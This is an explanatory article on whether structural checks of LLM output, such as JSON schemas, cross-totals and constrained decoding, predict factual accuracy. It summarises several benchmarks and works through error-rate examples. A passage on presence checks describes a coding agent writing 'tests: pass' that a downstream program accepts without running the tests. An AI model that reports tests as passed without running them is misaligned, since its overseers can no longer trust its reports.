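# Whether structural checks on AI-generated outputs predict their factual accuracy

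## What does a structural check test, and when is passing it evidence of truth?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce much of their text for other software instead of human readers. For example, a model may turn an invoice into a database record, fill in the arguments of a function call, or write code that a build system compiles. This software can't process free prose, so developers usually put an automatic test between the model and whatever uses its output. The test checks the output's form, such as whether the text parses, whether the required fields are there, or whether every claim carries a citation. Outputs that fail go back to the model or to a person, while those that pass often go straight to the receiving software.

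A *structural check* examines the form of an output without comparing its content with the facts. Structural checks are easy to run, give the same result every time, and catch errors that matter, such as a missing brace that can stop a data pipeline. They become a problem when people treat a pass as a sign that the content is right. *Factual accuracy* means agreement with a *ground truth*, a reference answer established independently of the check. Whether passing a structural check makes an output more likely to be accurate, and by how much, depends on what the check examines and what kinds of errors the model makes.

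### From parsing to cross-totals

The most basic check is parsing. Most of these systems use JSON, a format that represents data as named fields inside curly braces. A parser rejects any text that breaks JSON's grammar, for instance with a trailing comma. If a model is asked who won the 2020 World Series, a parser will accept both `{"winner": "Los Angeles Dodgers"}` and `{"banana": 7}` as output. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* distinguishes "JSON mode", which ensures only that the output parses, from a stricter mode that also makes the output match a schema.

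A *schema* lists the fields that an output must have, with the type and permitted values of each. Developers commonly write schemas in JSON Schema, a language that can require a date to be a string, a quantity to be a number above zero, or a status to be one of four words. The 2020-12 edition of the standard, JSON Schema (2022), puts its validation keywords under the heading "A Vocabulary for Structural Validation". Wright (2019), in *Scope of JSON Schema Validation*, explained that structural validation makes assertions about a single value, such as "this value is an array". He gave a list of the world's countries as an example of what to leave out of structural rules, because a country named Elbonia, which doesn't exist now, could form some day.

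*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for the body that standardises internet protocols, makes this limit a requirement. A validator must accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself. Checking an outside source is possible, but it is beyond the scope of the standard. Under this rule, the "email" format tests whether a string follows the grammar of a mailbox address, so an address that belongs to nobody passes. Wright pointed out that you have to send an email to an address to find out whether it works.

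An invoice makes the gap concrete. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for Claude, uses one as an example: Acme Corp owes $500.00, for 2 widgets at $150.00 each and a setup fee of $200.00. Suppose a model reads that invoice and returns this record:

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "12345",
  "date": "2024-01-15",
  "total_amount": 500.00,
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "widget", "quantity": 2, "unit_price": 105.00},
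    {"description": "setup fee", "quantity": 1, "unit_price": 200.00}
  ],
  "customer_name": "Acme Corp"
}
```

A record can be *schema-valid*, with every field present, every type correct and the date properly formatted, and still give the wrong price for a widget. A stricter schema wouldn't help much, because a rule that prices must be positive accepts both 105 and 150. The schema could catch the error only if its author already knew the possible prices and listed them, and the check would then depend on that list rather than on the record's structure.

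A *presence check* tests even less of the content, only whether a required section, field or phrase is there. The `required` keyword in a schema is one example, but many presence checks run over free text. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, give an example involving coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks in several steps. A downstream program accepts an agent's report if it contains the string "tests: pass". The program doesn't run the tests, so it can't distinguish an agent that ran them from one that only wrote the words. It would also accept "I could not get tests: pass to appear" and reject a truthful "all 14 tests passed". Romanchuk and Bondar present this as a schematic pattern, not as code from a particular product. They call it format validation as opposed to content verification, and their point applies to any mechanism that treats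 a reported status as a verified one.

Some checks look outside the output to see whether a cited item exists. One gate in *CANONIC*, a system for admitting documents to a corpus (Hadley, 2026), requires each claim to cite a commit, which is a saved change recorded in a repository. The gate confirms that the commit exists but not that it records a true observation, so a claim will pass if somebody writes a hallucinated finding into a real commit and cites it. Another gate requires a definition for every term but accepts circular definitions. Hadley compares both limits to those of a compiler, which accepts a well-formed program even if it computes the wrong answer.

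The last kind of check compares parts of the output with each other. On the invoice record, a *cross-total check* multiplies quantities by prices and adds the results: 2 × 105 + 200 = 410. The stated total is 500, so the check rejects the record. Wright classes comparisons between values as consistency validation, which he separates from structural validation in his narrower sense. Developers generally have to write a cross-total check in their own code because JSON Schema can't express it. It still counts as a structural check here because it uses only the output, not the invoice. The mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, and the record would have passed if the model had copied the price correctly but misread the date.

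### Right about the source, or right about the world

The price of 105 is wrong because the invoice has 150, but an invoice can be wrong too. Suppose the supplier had agreed to charge $140 a widget and a clerk typed 150. A record with 150 would match the invoice but misstate what the customer owes. The correct price, 140, would not match the invoice.

Whether an output is true depends on the reference it is checked against. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which studies business tasks such as extracting fields and writing database queries, defines "task-specific correctness" as agreement with source facts, query results, citations or the workflow's own ground truth. For extraction, that is normally a sensible standard, because a data-entry system should reproduce what is on an invoice, not correct it. When a model answers a question from memory,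 there is no source document, so the answer can only be checked against the world. A cited claim must be checked against both the cited work and the world, because the work may not support the claim, or may support it and be wrong.

The choice affects the error rates of even a purely internal check like the cross-total, although the check itself behaves the same way. Suppose the supplier made an arithmetic mistake and printed a total of $550. A model that copies every figure faithfully will produce a record that fails the check. That rejection is a false alarm when measured against the invoice, but a success when measured against the amount the customer owes.

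### How a developer can make every output pass

Developers originally used schemas to check whether finished documents were valid, but they can also use them to steer generation, a technique called *constrained decoding*. *How JSON Schema makes LLM output reliable* (JSON Schema, 2025), a post by the generation-software company .txt on the JSON Schema site, describes using the same schema for both purposes. Constrained decoding changes what passing a structural check means.

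A language model produces *tokens*, which are short strings of characters. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token and appends it to the text. Constrained decoding intervenes between the scores and the draw:

1. Before generation starts, the provider's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid documents. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the choice of a context-free grammar by the need to handle nesting: simpler finite-state machines struggle to match brackets in deeply nested data.
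2. The model scores all the tokens as usual.
3. A parser that has followed the text so far works out which tokens could legally come next. In OpenAI's example the schema has one numeric field named "value". An opening brace is legal at the very start, and no longer legal once the text has reached `{"val`.
4. The software sets the score of every illegal token to minus infinity, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the step. Those tokens then have probability zero, and the probabilities of the others grow so that they again add up to one.
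5. The software draws a token from those that remain, appends it, and returns to step 2 until the document is complete.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula for step 4. Write $p(v)$ for the model's original probability of token $v$, and $Z$ for the total probability of all the legal tokens. The new probability is

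$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z} \text{ if } v \text{ is legal, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the parser is exact, every completed string fits the grammar by construction, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) puts it.

The formula also shows that the technique can't change the odds between two legal tokens $u$ and $v$, because $Z$ cancels in $q(u)/q(v)$. Suppose that, on reaching the widget price, a model gives 50% to "150", 30% to "105" and 20% to "unclear", and that each is a single token for simplicity. The field has to hold a number, so the technique removes "unclear", the only answer that would have alerted somebody. The right price, 150, rises to 62.5% and the wrong one, 105, rises to 37.5%, so the odds are still five to three.

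OpenAI warns developers that a model given a schema will always try to fill it, and so may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case, and a developer can also permit `null` in a field. Both measures let the model leave a value blank without violating the schema, but it may still invent one.

A schema's field names can also affect accuracy. They come before the field values in the generated text, so they influence what the model writes next, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* treats them as a kind of instruction for that reason. Enforcing a schema may therefore make a model's answers somewhat better or worse, but this effect on how many outputs are true is separate from whether the verdict "valid" helps anyone tell the true outputs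 from the false ones.

Despite the guarantee, the output may break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. Anthropic adds that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, and that its grammars don't enforce numerical limits such as a minimum. Some of its software libraries put the minimum in the field's description, where the model can read it, and then check the finished answer against the original schema. A validator can therefore still find schema violations in the output of such a system. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to prepare for outputs that comply with the schema but contain semantically wrong values, and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) counts these errors separately from broken structure.

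### Verdict against truth

Comparing a checker's verdict on each output with whether the output is true shows how much evidence a pass provides. A *checker* here is anything that accepts or rejects outputs, such as a schema validator, a test suite, another model or a person. An output counts as false if it contains any wrong value. There are four possibilities: an output can be true and accepted, true and rejected, false and accepted, or false and rejected.

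| | Output is true | Output is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | correct acceptance | accepted error |
| **Checker rejects** | false alarm | detected error |

The *detection rate* is the share of false outputs that the checker rejects. The *false acceptance rate* is the remaining share, which the checker accepts. The *false alarm rate* is the share of true outputs that the checker rejects. These names are less ambiguous than "true positive" and "false positive", because some researchers call a caught error a positive and others use the word for an accepted output.

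Differences in denominators cause nearly as much confusion as differences in names. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) uses a "wrong-valid-schema rate", the fraction of all examples that fit the schema but fail the correctness test. The false acceptance rate divides the same errors by the number of false outputs alone, so it can be far larger.

A single number for how well a checker separates true from false is

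$$J = \text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}.$$

Medical statisticians call J Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a checker that rejects true and false outputs at the same rate, however high that rate is. Since each rejection rate is one minus a pass rate, J also equals P(pass | true) − P(pass | false), where P(pass | true) is the probability that a true output passes.

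Dividing those same two probabilities, instead of subtracting them, gives the *likelihood ratio* of a pass:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false})}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an accepted output is true equal the odds before the check times this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs contains 800 that are true and 200 that are false. Someone who accepts them all is right 80% of the time, or at odds of four to one. The batch then goes through three different checks.

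| Check | True outputs accepted | False outputs accepted | J | Likelihood ratio | True among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema, applied afterwards | 784 of 800 (98%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0.08 | 1.09 | 81.3% |
| Cross-total | 792 of 800 (99%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.69 | 3.3 | 93.0% |
| Schema, enforced by constrained decoding | 800 of 800 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 | 1 | 80% |

The schema check accepts 964 outputs, of which 784 are true. All that validation has moved the share of true outputs by 1.3 percentage points. The cross-total accepts 852, of which 792 are true, and cuts the number of accepted errors from 200 to 60. With constrained decoding the schema check has a perfect pass rate, and the person downstream knows exactly as much as before: four in five are true. (The example holds the number of true outputs fixed. If enforcing the schema changed the model's answers,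 the 80% would be some other figure, and the pass would still add nothing to it.)

Failing a structural check is decent evidence that an output is false. The schema check rejects 20 false outputs and 16 true ones, so 56% of the outputs it rejects are false, compared with 20% of the whole batch. But it rejects few outputs, and most of the errors that matter are in the much larger group that passes. Of the 148 outputs the cross-total check rejects, 140 (95%) are false.

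J and the likelihood ratio can rank checkers differently, because J measures how well a checker separates true outputs from false ones overall, while the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single pass indicates truth. A very strict checker might accept only 10% of true outputs and 1% of false ones. Its J is 0.09, about the same as the schema check's, but its likelihood ratio is 10. Of the 82 outputs it accepts from the batch, 80 are true, but it also rejects 720 true outputs.

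The accuracy of the accepted outputs is separate from both numbers. If 990 of 1,000 outputs were true to begin with, 99.1% of those that passed the schema check would be true, but nearly all of that accuracy would come from the model. To measure the check's own contribution, we have to compare the accuracy of the accepted outputs with that of the full set before checking. For a real check, that takes an audit, in which somebody establishes the truth of a sample by other means.

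Adding more checks doesn't always strengthen the evidence. If two checks err independently, given whether the output is true, their likelihood ratios multiply. But a check that every output passes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing a hundred such checks is no evidence of truth. A second check also adds nothing if it catches only errors the first already catches, even if it works well on its own.

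### Why some checks of form track truth

The cross-total check works better than the schema check in this example because an invoice gives the total twice, once as a printed figure and once as the sum of the line items. A model that misreads one will usually read the other correctly, and the mismatch reveals the error. A schema check has no second copy to compare against, so it would accept a widget price of either 105 or 150.

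This could also explain a false acceptance rate like 30%. Suppose 140 of the 200 false records have a wrong amount that makes the sum wrong, and the other 60 have a wrong date or customer. The cross-total would catch only the 140, so it would accept 30% of the false records. If every error in a batch concerned a date, the same check would detect none of them, and its J would be −0.01 because it would still raise a few false alarms over invoices with faulty arithmetic. So a J measured on one mix of errors may not hold for another.

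Check digits rest on the same principle, with the redundancy added on purpose. The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is calculated from the first twelve so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7, the sum is 100. Changing a single digit changes the sum by 1 to 9, or by three times that amount, which is never a multiple of 10, so the check catches every single-digit error. It also catches a swap of two different neighbouring digits, unless they differ by 5.

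A random string of thirteen digits passes the ISBN check one time in ten. If all errors were random strings and all correct numbers passed, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 10. In a batch where 80% of the ISBNs were correct, 97.6% of those that passed would be correct. A pass is no evidence against errors that produce valid ISBNs, such as when a model gives the ISBN of the wrong book or uses the check-digit rule to compute one for a book that doesn't exist.

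Double-entry bookkeeping shows the same pattern. A bookkeeper enters each transaction twice, as a debit to one account and a credit to another, so total debits must equal total credits. The totals will differ if the bookkeeper enters a wrong amount on one side, but they will still match if the bookkeeper forgets a transaction or enters the same wrong amount on both sides.

These failures all happened because the two copies weren't independent, which is a serious worry when a model writes both. The cross-total works on the invoice record if the model read the total off the page. But if it misread the price as 105 and added up its own line items, it would write 410, and the record would be consistent and wrong. A developer can't tell from a balanced record which of the two happened. Having a separate run extract the total without access to the line items restores some independence, though two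 runs of one model may well misread the same blurred digit.

An ordinary schema check can detect some false outputs even though it has no deliberate redundancy. In the hypothetical batch, it passed 98% of the true outputs and 90% of the false ones. A gap like that could arise because one cause produces both kinds of failure: a model that loses its place in a long document may drop a required field and also get other values wrong. Constrained decoding removes this warning sign by forcing the output to fit the schema without correcting the model's confusion. The phrase "tests: pass" is weak evidence for a related reason, since an agent that skipped the tests can write it as easily as one that ran them.

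JSON Schema allows checks that carry no information. Dusseault and colleagues define the schema `true`, which every JSON document satisfies, and the schema `false`, which no document satisfies. Both have a J of 0, because `true` catches no errors and `false` rejects every correct output along with every error. When a model completes an output under exact constrained decoding, validating it against the schema again is equivalent to validating it against `true`.

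## How often are outputs that fit their schema wrong?

Several research groups have checked the same outputs against both a schema and reference answers. Nearly all outputs from good models fit the schema. Of those, the share that contain a wrong value ranges from about 1% for summaries in one study to roughly half for records extracted from Wikipedia text in another, and is even higher for harder sources. Strict scoring and faulty reference answers account for some of these errors, but not most.

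### Valid records, wrong values

Singh and colleagues built *The Structured Output Benchmark* from 5,000 text records, 209 records from PDF pages and 115 from recorded meetings. The text records come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Each of the 21 models had to answer a question about the source as a JSON object that fitted a given schema. The models received every source as text, with transcripts in place of page images and sound, so the scores mostly reflect how well they extract facts rather than how well they process images or audio.

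The main score, *value accuracy*, is the share of values in the reference answer that the model reproduced exactly. A separate score counts the records in which everything matched.

| Source | Best value accuracy | That model's schema pass rate | Best share of records fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% | 52.6% |
| Document pages | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 99.5% | 13.0% |
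| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | under 1% |

In the benchmark's overall ranking, 19 of the 21 models produced output that fit the schema more than 93% of the time, but text makes up 93% of the weight in that ranking. On document pages alone, 18 of the 21 models fell below 93%. Meetings were hardest, perhaps because their transcripts averaged about 7,400 tokens, eight times the length of the text sources.

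On text, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs fit the schema, but only 48.6% fully matched the reference answer. By that standard 51.4% were wrong, and the schema check rejected 0.03%, so it caught fewer than one wrong output in 500. GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker open model, broke the schema in 14.2% of its outputs and got 62.4% wrong, so the check caught about 23% of its wrong outputs. Keeping only the outputs that passed would raise GPT-OSS-20B's share of fully correct records from 37.6% to 43.8%, but GPT-5.4's would stay at 48.6%. As models get better at following a schema, the check rejects fewer outputs, even when half the records still contain an error.

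Even the 23% slightly overstates how well the check works. Every reference answer fits its schema, so any output that breaks the schema is counted as wrong, and the false alarm rate has to be zero. Outside a benchmark, schema checks do reject good content. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) collected 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the schema stated only in the prompt. Of the 1,126 failures, 681 had a Markdown code fence around the JSON, a row of backticks that a strict parser rejects. Once Verma removed the fence, 48.0% of those passed. Another model had to produce an identifier for something named after a street address and wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but breaks a rule that identifiers start with a letter. Verma did not check whether the values were correct, so the study gives no false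 alarm rate, but the rate is clearly above zero.

### How strict is the matching?

*The Structured Output Benchmark* gives no credit for a value that has the same meaning as the reference but different wording. On a question about whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito share a nationality, "United States" scores zero if the reference has "American" for Ashby. A model also loses the point for "First of December" where the reference has "December 1st", and for an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". Lists must follow the reference's order, so a list with the correct items in a different order can score zero.

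Other mismatches are clear errors. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, and a model returned 25 to 35. In a text record, a model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source had only "country music artist". The addition is arguably harmless, but the source doesn't support it.

Singh and colleagues don't report how many mismatches are real errors and how many are differences of wording, but they do report a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. With that score, GPT-5.4 rises from 82.5% to 88.7% on text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23.7% to 46.4% on meetings. Strict matching may therefore explain a good part of the low meeting results, though shared words are a crude test of meaning. The wrong answer "25 to 35" gets partial credit against "15 to 35 years", while "United States" gets none against "American".

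Whole outputs are wrong far more often than single fields because one wrong field makes the whole output wrong. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, tested five models on tasks that included describing data tables in seven fields. Gemini 3 Pro got 96.4% of the fields right but only 77% of the outputs fully right. Independent errors would produce the same result, since 0.964 to the seventh power is 0.77. On a task with 56 categories of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of outputs. On insurance claims, no model got more than 40% of outputs fully right. Which measure matters depends on the use, since a search index can tolerate one bad field in fifty but a payment system usually can't.

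*The Structured Output Benchmark* reports similar findings from two other benchmarks, both from February 2026. ExtractBench, by Ferguson and colleagues, pairs 35 PDF documents with schemas that cover 12,867 fields, and leading models achieved a field-level pass rate of 4.6%. LLMStructBench, by Tenckhoff and colleagues, tested 22 models with five prompting strategies. The choice of strategy mattered more than the size of the model, and outputs with valid structure still contained errors of meaning. As the gap between 4.6% and 83.0% shows, these scores depend heavily on the documents, the schemas and the scoring rules, so none of them is a general error rate for schema-valid output.

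### Does a higher pass rate mark a more accurate model?

The overall results of *The Structured Output Benchmark* seem at first to show that models that break their schema less often also get more values right. Across the 21 models, the correlation between schema pass rate and value accuracy is about +0.66, where +1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect line and 0 would mean no linear relation.

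That correlation comes from two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Ministral-3-14B, which rank last on both measures. GPT-OSS-20B fits the schema 84.5% of the time and has a value accuracy of 66.7%, while Ministral-3-14B fits it 90.6% of the time and has a value accuracy of 70.0%. Without them, the correlation is about −0.24, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 19 models.

Part of the positive correlation comes from how the benchmark scores outputs. It sets value accuracy to zero for any output that breaks its schema, even if the values are correct. If two models' valid outputs are both 80% accurate, a model that always fits the schema scores 80%, while one that fits it 85% of the time scores 68%. The entire 12-point difference comes from the zeros given to invalid outputs.

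Dividing each model's accuracy by its pass rate roughly undoes this by estimating the accuracy of its valid outputs alone. The correlation across all 21 models then falls to about −0.12. GPT-OSS-20B rises from the lowest accuracy to about 79%, slightly above GPT-5. Schematron-8B's outputs fit the schema 98.7% of the time, more often than nearly every other model's, and the ones that fit have an estimated accuracy of 74%.

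Giving broken outputs an accuracy score of zero is reasonable because a program can't use the correct values in a record it can't read. But the zeros make the accuracy score partly a measure of validity, so it can't be independent evidence that validity predicts accuracy.

Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose model for structured extraction, Interfaze-Beta, ranks sixth overall. The order of the models deserves some caution because JigsawStack chose the tasks and scoring rules. That conflict of interest is less likely to explain the gap between validity and accuracy, which appears for every model, including Interfaze-Beta.

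### The same question in business software

Shapiro and colleagues measured how often schema-valid outputs fail in ordinary office tasks. They tested one model, GPT-4o mini, with six Python implementations, each a different software library for passing a schema to a model and reading the answer back. They ran 300 distinct tasks three times through each implementation, for a total of 5,400 runs, and 3,691 of these produced schema-valid output. Automatic task scorers flagged 1,290 of the valid outputs, or 35%.

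| Task | Schema-valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing a support request | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing a database query | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising a report | 737 | 9 | 1% |

Any output that scores below 0.99 is flagged, so an invoice record with one wrong field out of ten counts the same as a record that is wrong throughout. Shapiro and colleagues call the flags candidates, and human reviewers have not yet confirmed them. The 1,290 flags also don't represent 1,290 separate mistakes. Each task appears in 18 runs, so one ambiguous invoice or faulty scoring rule could produce up to 18 flags.

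The rates differ between tasks partly because the scorers differ. For a database query, the scorer runs the query and compares the results, so two differently worded queries can both be right. For a summary, it checks for expected facts and penalises unsupported content, which is a looser test than matching every field of an invoice. The 1% for summaries may mean GPT-4o mini summarises well or the scorer misses subtle errors.

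Every output fit its schema with the libraries PydanticAI and LangGraph, but only 38.8% did with OpenAI's plain software kit and no extra library, although the model and the schema were the same. The low rate looks more like a fault in the connecting code than a limitation of the model. In a smaller pilot of 25 tasks, the plain kit produced valid output every time. In the main run, its rate was exactly 33.3% on three of the five tasks, as would happen if one attempt in three had worked and the other two had failed throughout.

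The published averages suggest that invalid outputs score zero. If so, dividing average quality by the validity rate gives the average quality of the valid outputs alone, which is between 0.91 and 0.95 for all six implementations. Valid outputs from CrewAI, which had the lowest validity rate at 32.8%, were about as good as those from PydanticAI, which had 100%. The raw averages therefore differ mainly because some libraries produce valid outputs more often, not because their valid outputs are much better.

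### When the reference answer is wrong

When a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, a model that extracts the right value is marked wrong. Goh and Mueller ran several public extraction datasets through Cleanlab, a program that looks for wrong labels, and found so many errors that they would put little trust in accuracy estimates based on those datasets. In FIRE, a set of financial news snippets, the reference answers included certain items in one example and left out equivalent items in another. Some instructions were too vague for anyone to judge whether an extraction was right. The reference answers for a set of lease contracts and a set of personal information also had clear mistakes.

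Goh and Mueller illustrate the errors with examples that anyone can check, but they give no error rates, so it is hard to know how far the errors distort a score. They work for the company that sells Cleanlab, and that company has an interest in the problem being large.

For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh and colleagues drew five random samples of 100 text records and found errors in about 3%, after people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had reviewed the set. That is too few to explain why the best model failed to match 47% of the text records. Gemini 2.5 Flash also drafted some of the reference answers and is one of the 21 ranked models, so exact matching might favour its wording.

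The July *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents unrelated to the February benchmark of the same name, used several models instead of one to produce reference values. Its builders found no single extraction system reliable enough for real documents, and systems from the same model family shared mistakes. They therefore accepted values on which independent systems agreed, while people checked the scanned forms. This should remove errors that only one system makes, but an error that every system makes would still enter the reference, and the benchmark would then mark a correct answer as wrong.

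### Does enforcing a schema change the answers?

Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the schema, so every completed output is valid, but some researchers argue that it also makes the answers worse. The dispute began in 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less well when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. The software company .txt replied that the comparison was unfair to the constrained models.

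The most worrying results come from small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Jaideep Ray tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 1,000 short problems each. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another the software enforced the schema.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that fit the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
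| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers in valid outputs | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answers in valid outputs | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema nearly halved the number of correct answers, but most of the lost answers had been in broken JSON that a program couldn't have used. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Wrong answers that fit the schema rose from about half of all outputs to nearly nine in ten.

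The prompt-only condition also shows how well a schema pass predicted that an answer was correct before the schema was enforced. J is the difference between the published pass rates for correct and wrong answers.

| Task | Correct answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 10% | 44% | −0.34 |
| Tracking who holds an object | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
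| True-or-false logic | 74% | 10% | 0.64 |
| All five tasks | 61% | 62% | −0.01 |

Passing the schema check was good evidence that an answer was right on the logic problems, but evidence that it was wrong on arithmetic. Ray doesn't give the cause, but perhaps the models that got the sum right tended to write out their working and spoil the JSON. When all five tasks were pooled, a pass carried no information about whether the answer was right. Enforcing the schema makes J zero on every task, so it removed a useful signal from the logic problems and a misleading one from the arithmetic.

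Enforcement raised accuracy for only one of the three models, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, because it was so bad at producing JSON unaided. SmolLM2's results also changed when Ray switched serving software, while the two Qwen models' results stayed about the same.

### A 30-minute meeting booked for three hours

In Ray's calendar experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Every output fit the schema, both when the prompt merely requested JSON and when the schema was enforced, so broken JSON can't explain the difference in accuracy. The share of correct entries was 91.5% when JSON was requested and 48.0% when the schema was enforced.

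In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model produced an entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. The entry was valid because the schema requires only that the duration be a whole number of minutes, at least one. A calendar would have accepted it. All 104 wrong entries in the enforced condition had a wrong duration, and in 102 of them that was the only error.

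This result is hard to square with how constrained decoding works. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't make a correct, permitted answer less likely if the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Enforcement divides the probability of each legal token by $Z_t$, the legal tokens' total at step $t$, which is at most 1. A correct answer $Y^*$ of $T$ tokens, all of them legal, therefore goes from probability $P(Y^*)$ to

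$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*).$$

The proof holds only if the grammar permits the correct answer in the form the model would write it. Correct answers in broken JSON also count as wrong in the proof, so it doesn't conflict with the fall from 19.7% to 11.0% in Ray's main experiment. The calendar result is different because the correct entries were already valid. They should have survived if the decoder had permitted everything the validator accepted and nothing else had changed.

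So something else probably changed. The decoder may have enforced a field order or spacing style that the schema leaves open, so that the model reached the duration field after different text. The prompts may also have differed. Either way, anyone who runs that combination of model and software faces the 43.5-point loss, but it isn't good evidence that blocking illegal tokens harms a model's judgment in general.

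Nguyen and colleagues also tested the claim on eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Given the same prompts and required formats, the models did as well or better when the format was enforced. In one task, which was to join the last letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer from that reasoning. Enforcing the format during extraction raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%.

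Much of the gain came from rules about the answer rather than from JSON syntax. The schema for the four-name task permitted exactly four letters, so a model about to write three or five had to write four instead, and sometimes that answer was right. The rule could not prevent a wrong answer that also had four letters. Rules of this kind produced gains of up to 17.4% in the experiments. They work because the developer already knows something about the correct answer, as with the list of known prices that would catch a misread invoice.

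### The request or the enforcement?

Asking for JSON and enforcing it are separate interventions, and much of the dispute is about which one lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared them on mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in JSON and three other formats. Six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format. Adding enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but average accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%.

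Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion using school mathematics problems. Asking Llama-3.1-8B for JSON lowered its accuracy from 83.9% to 80.5%, and enforcing the format lowered it further, to 55.2%. Asking Qwen3-8B for JSON raised its accuracy from 90.9% to 95.1%, and enforcing the format lowered it by only 1.2 points.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Lee and colleagues average over several subjects and formats, but for mathematics in JSON, the case closest to Verma's, enforcement increased the loss in four of their six models. In their test of Qwen3-8B, the loss grew from 9.1 to 15.6 points. They didn't test Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose accuracy fell sharply in Verma's study. It seems that requesting a format usually lowers accuracy on open models, that enforcing it often lowers accuracy a bit more on mathematics,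 and that a few combinations do very badly for reasons nobody has identified.

A flaw in the test setup can distort any of these figures, as Verma's first attempt shows. Qwen3-8B appeared to score 27.2% when answering freely, on a test where it normally scores about 92%, because it reasoned at length and hit its output limit before reaching an answer. Verma noticed the problem, which would have invalidated the format comparison.

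Letting a model work out its answer before formatting it removes most of the harm that formatting does to accuracy. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Ray found the same pattern in a small side experiment. When the formatting came last, 40.7% of answers were right, compared with 26.8% when the model had to put its answer straight into the schema.

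### Larger models and tool calls

Commercial models seem to suffer less. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored no more than about two points below their free-answer accuracy when JSON was requested or enforced. The exception came when the researchers enforced XML, another data format, on GPT-5.4 nano, and its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points. Instead of a solution, it would write something like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" inside well-formed answer tags.

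Even a large model can lose accuracy when its output is forced to fit a schema. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that enforcement raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered the first-try accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh and colleagues ran a small test on the meeting transcripts in which the provider enforced the schema. Gemini 2.5 Flash's value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%, but its pass rate also rose, from 86.0% to 95.6%, so fewer outputs received an automatic zero. Among valid outputs alone, accuracy barely changed, going from about 27.6% to 28.2%. The same calculation gives changes of less than one point for the other two models tested, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Enforcement also raised Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate, but it lowered GPT-5.4's from 86.9%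 to 80.8%.

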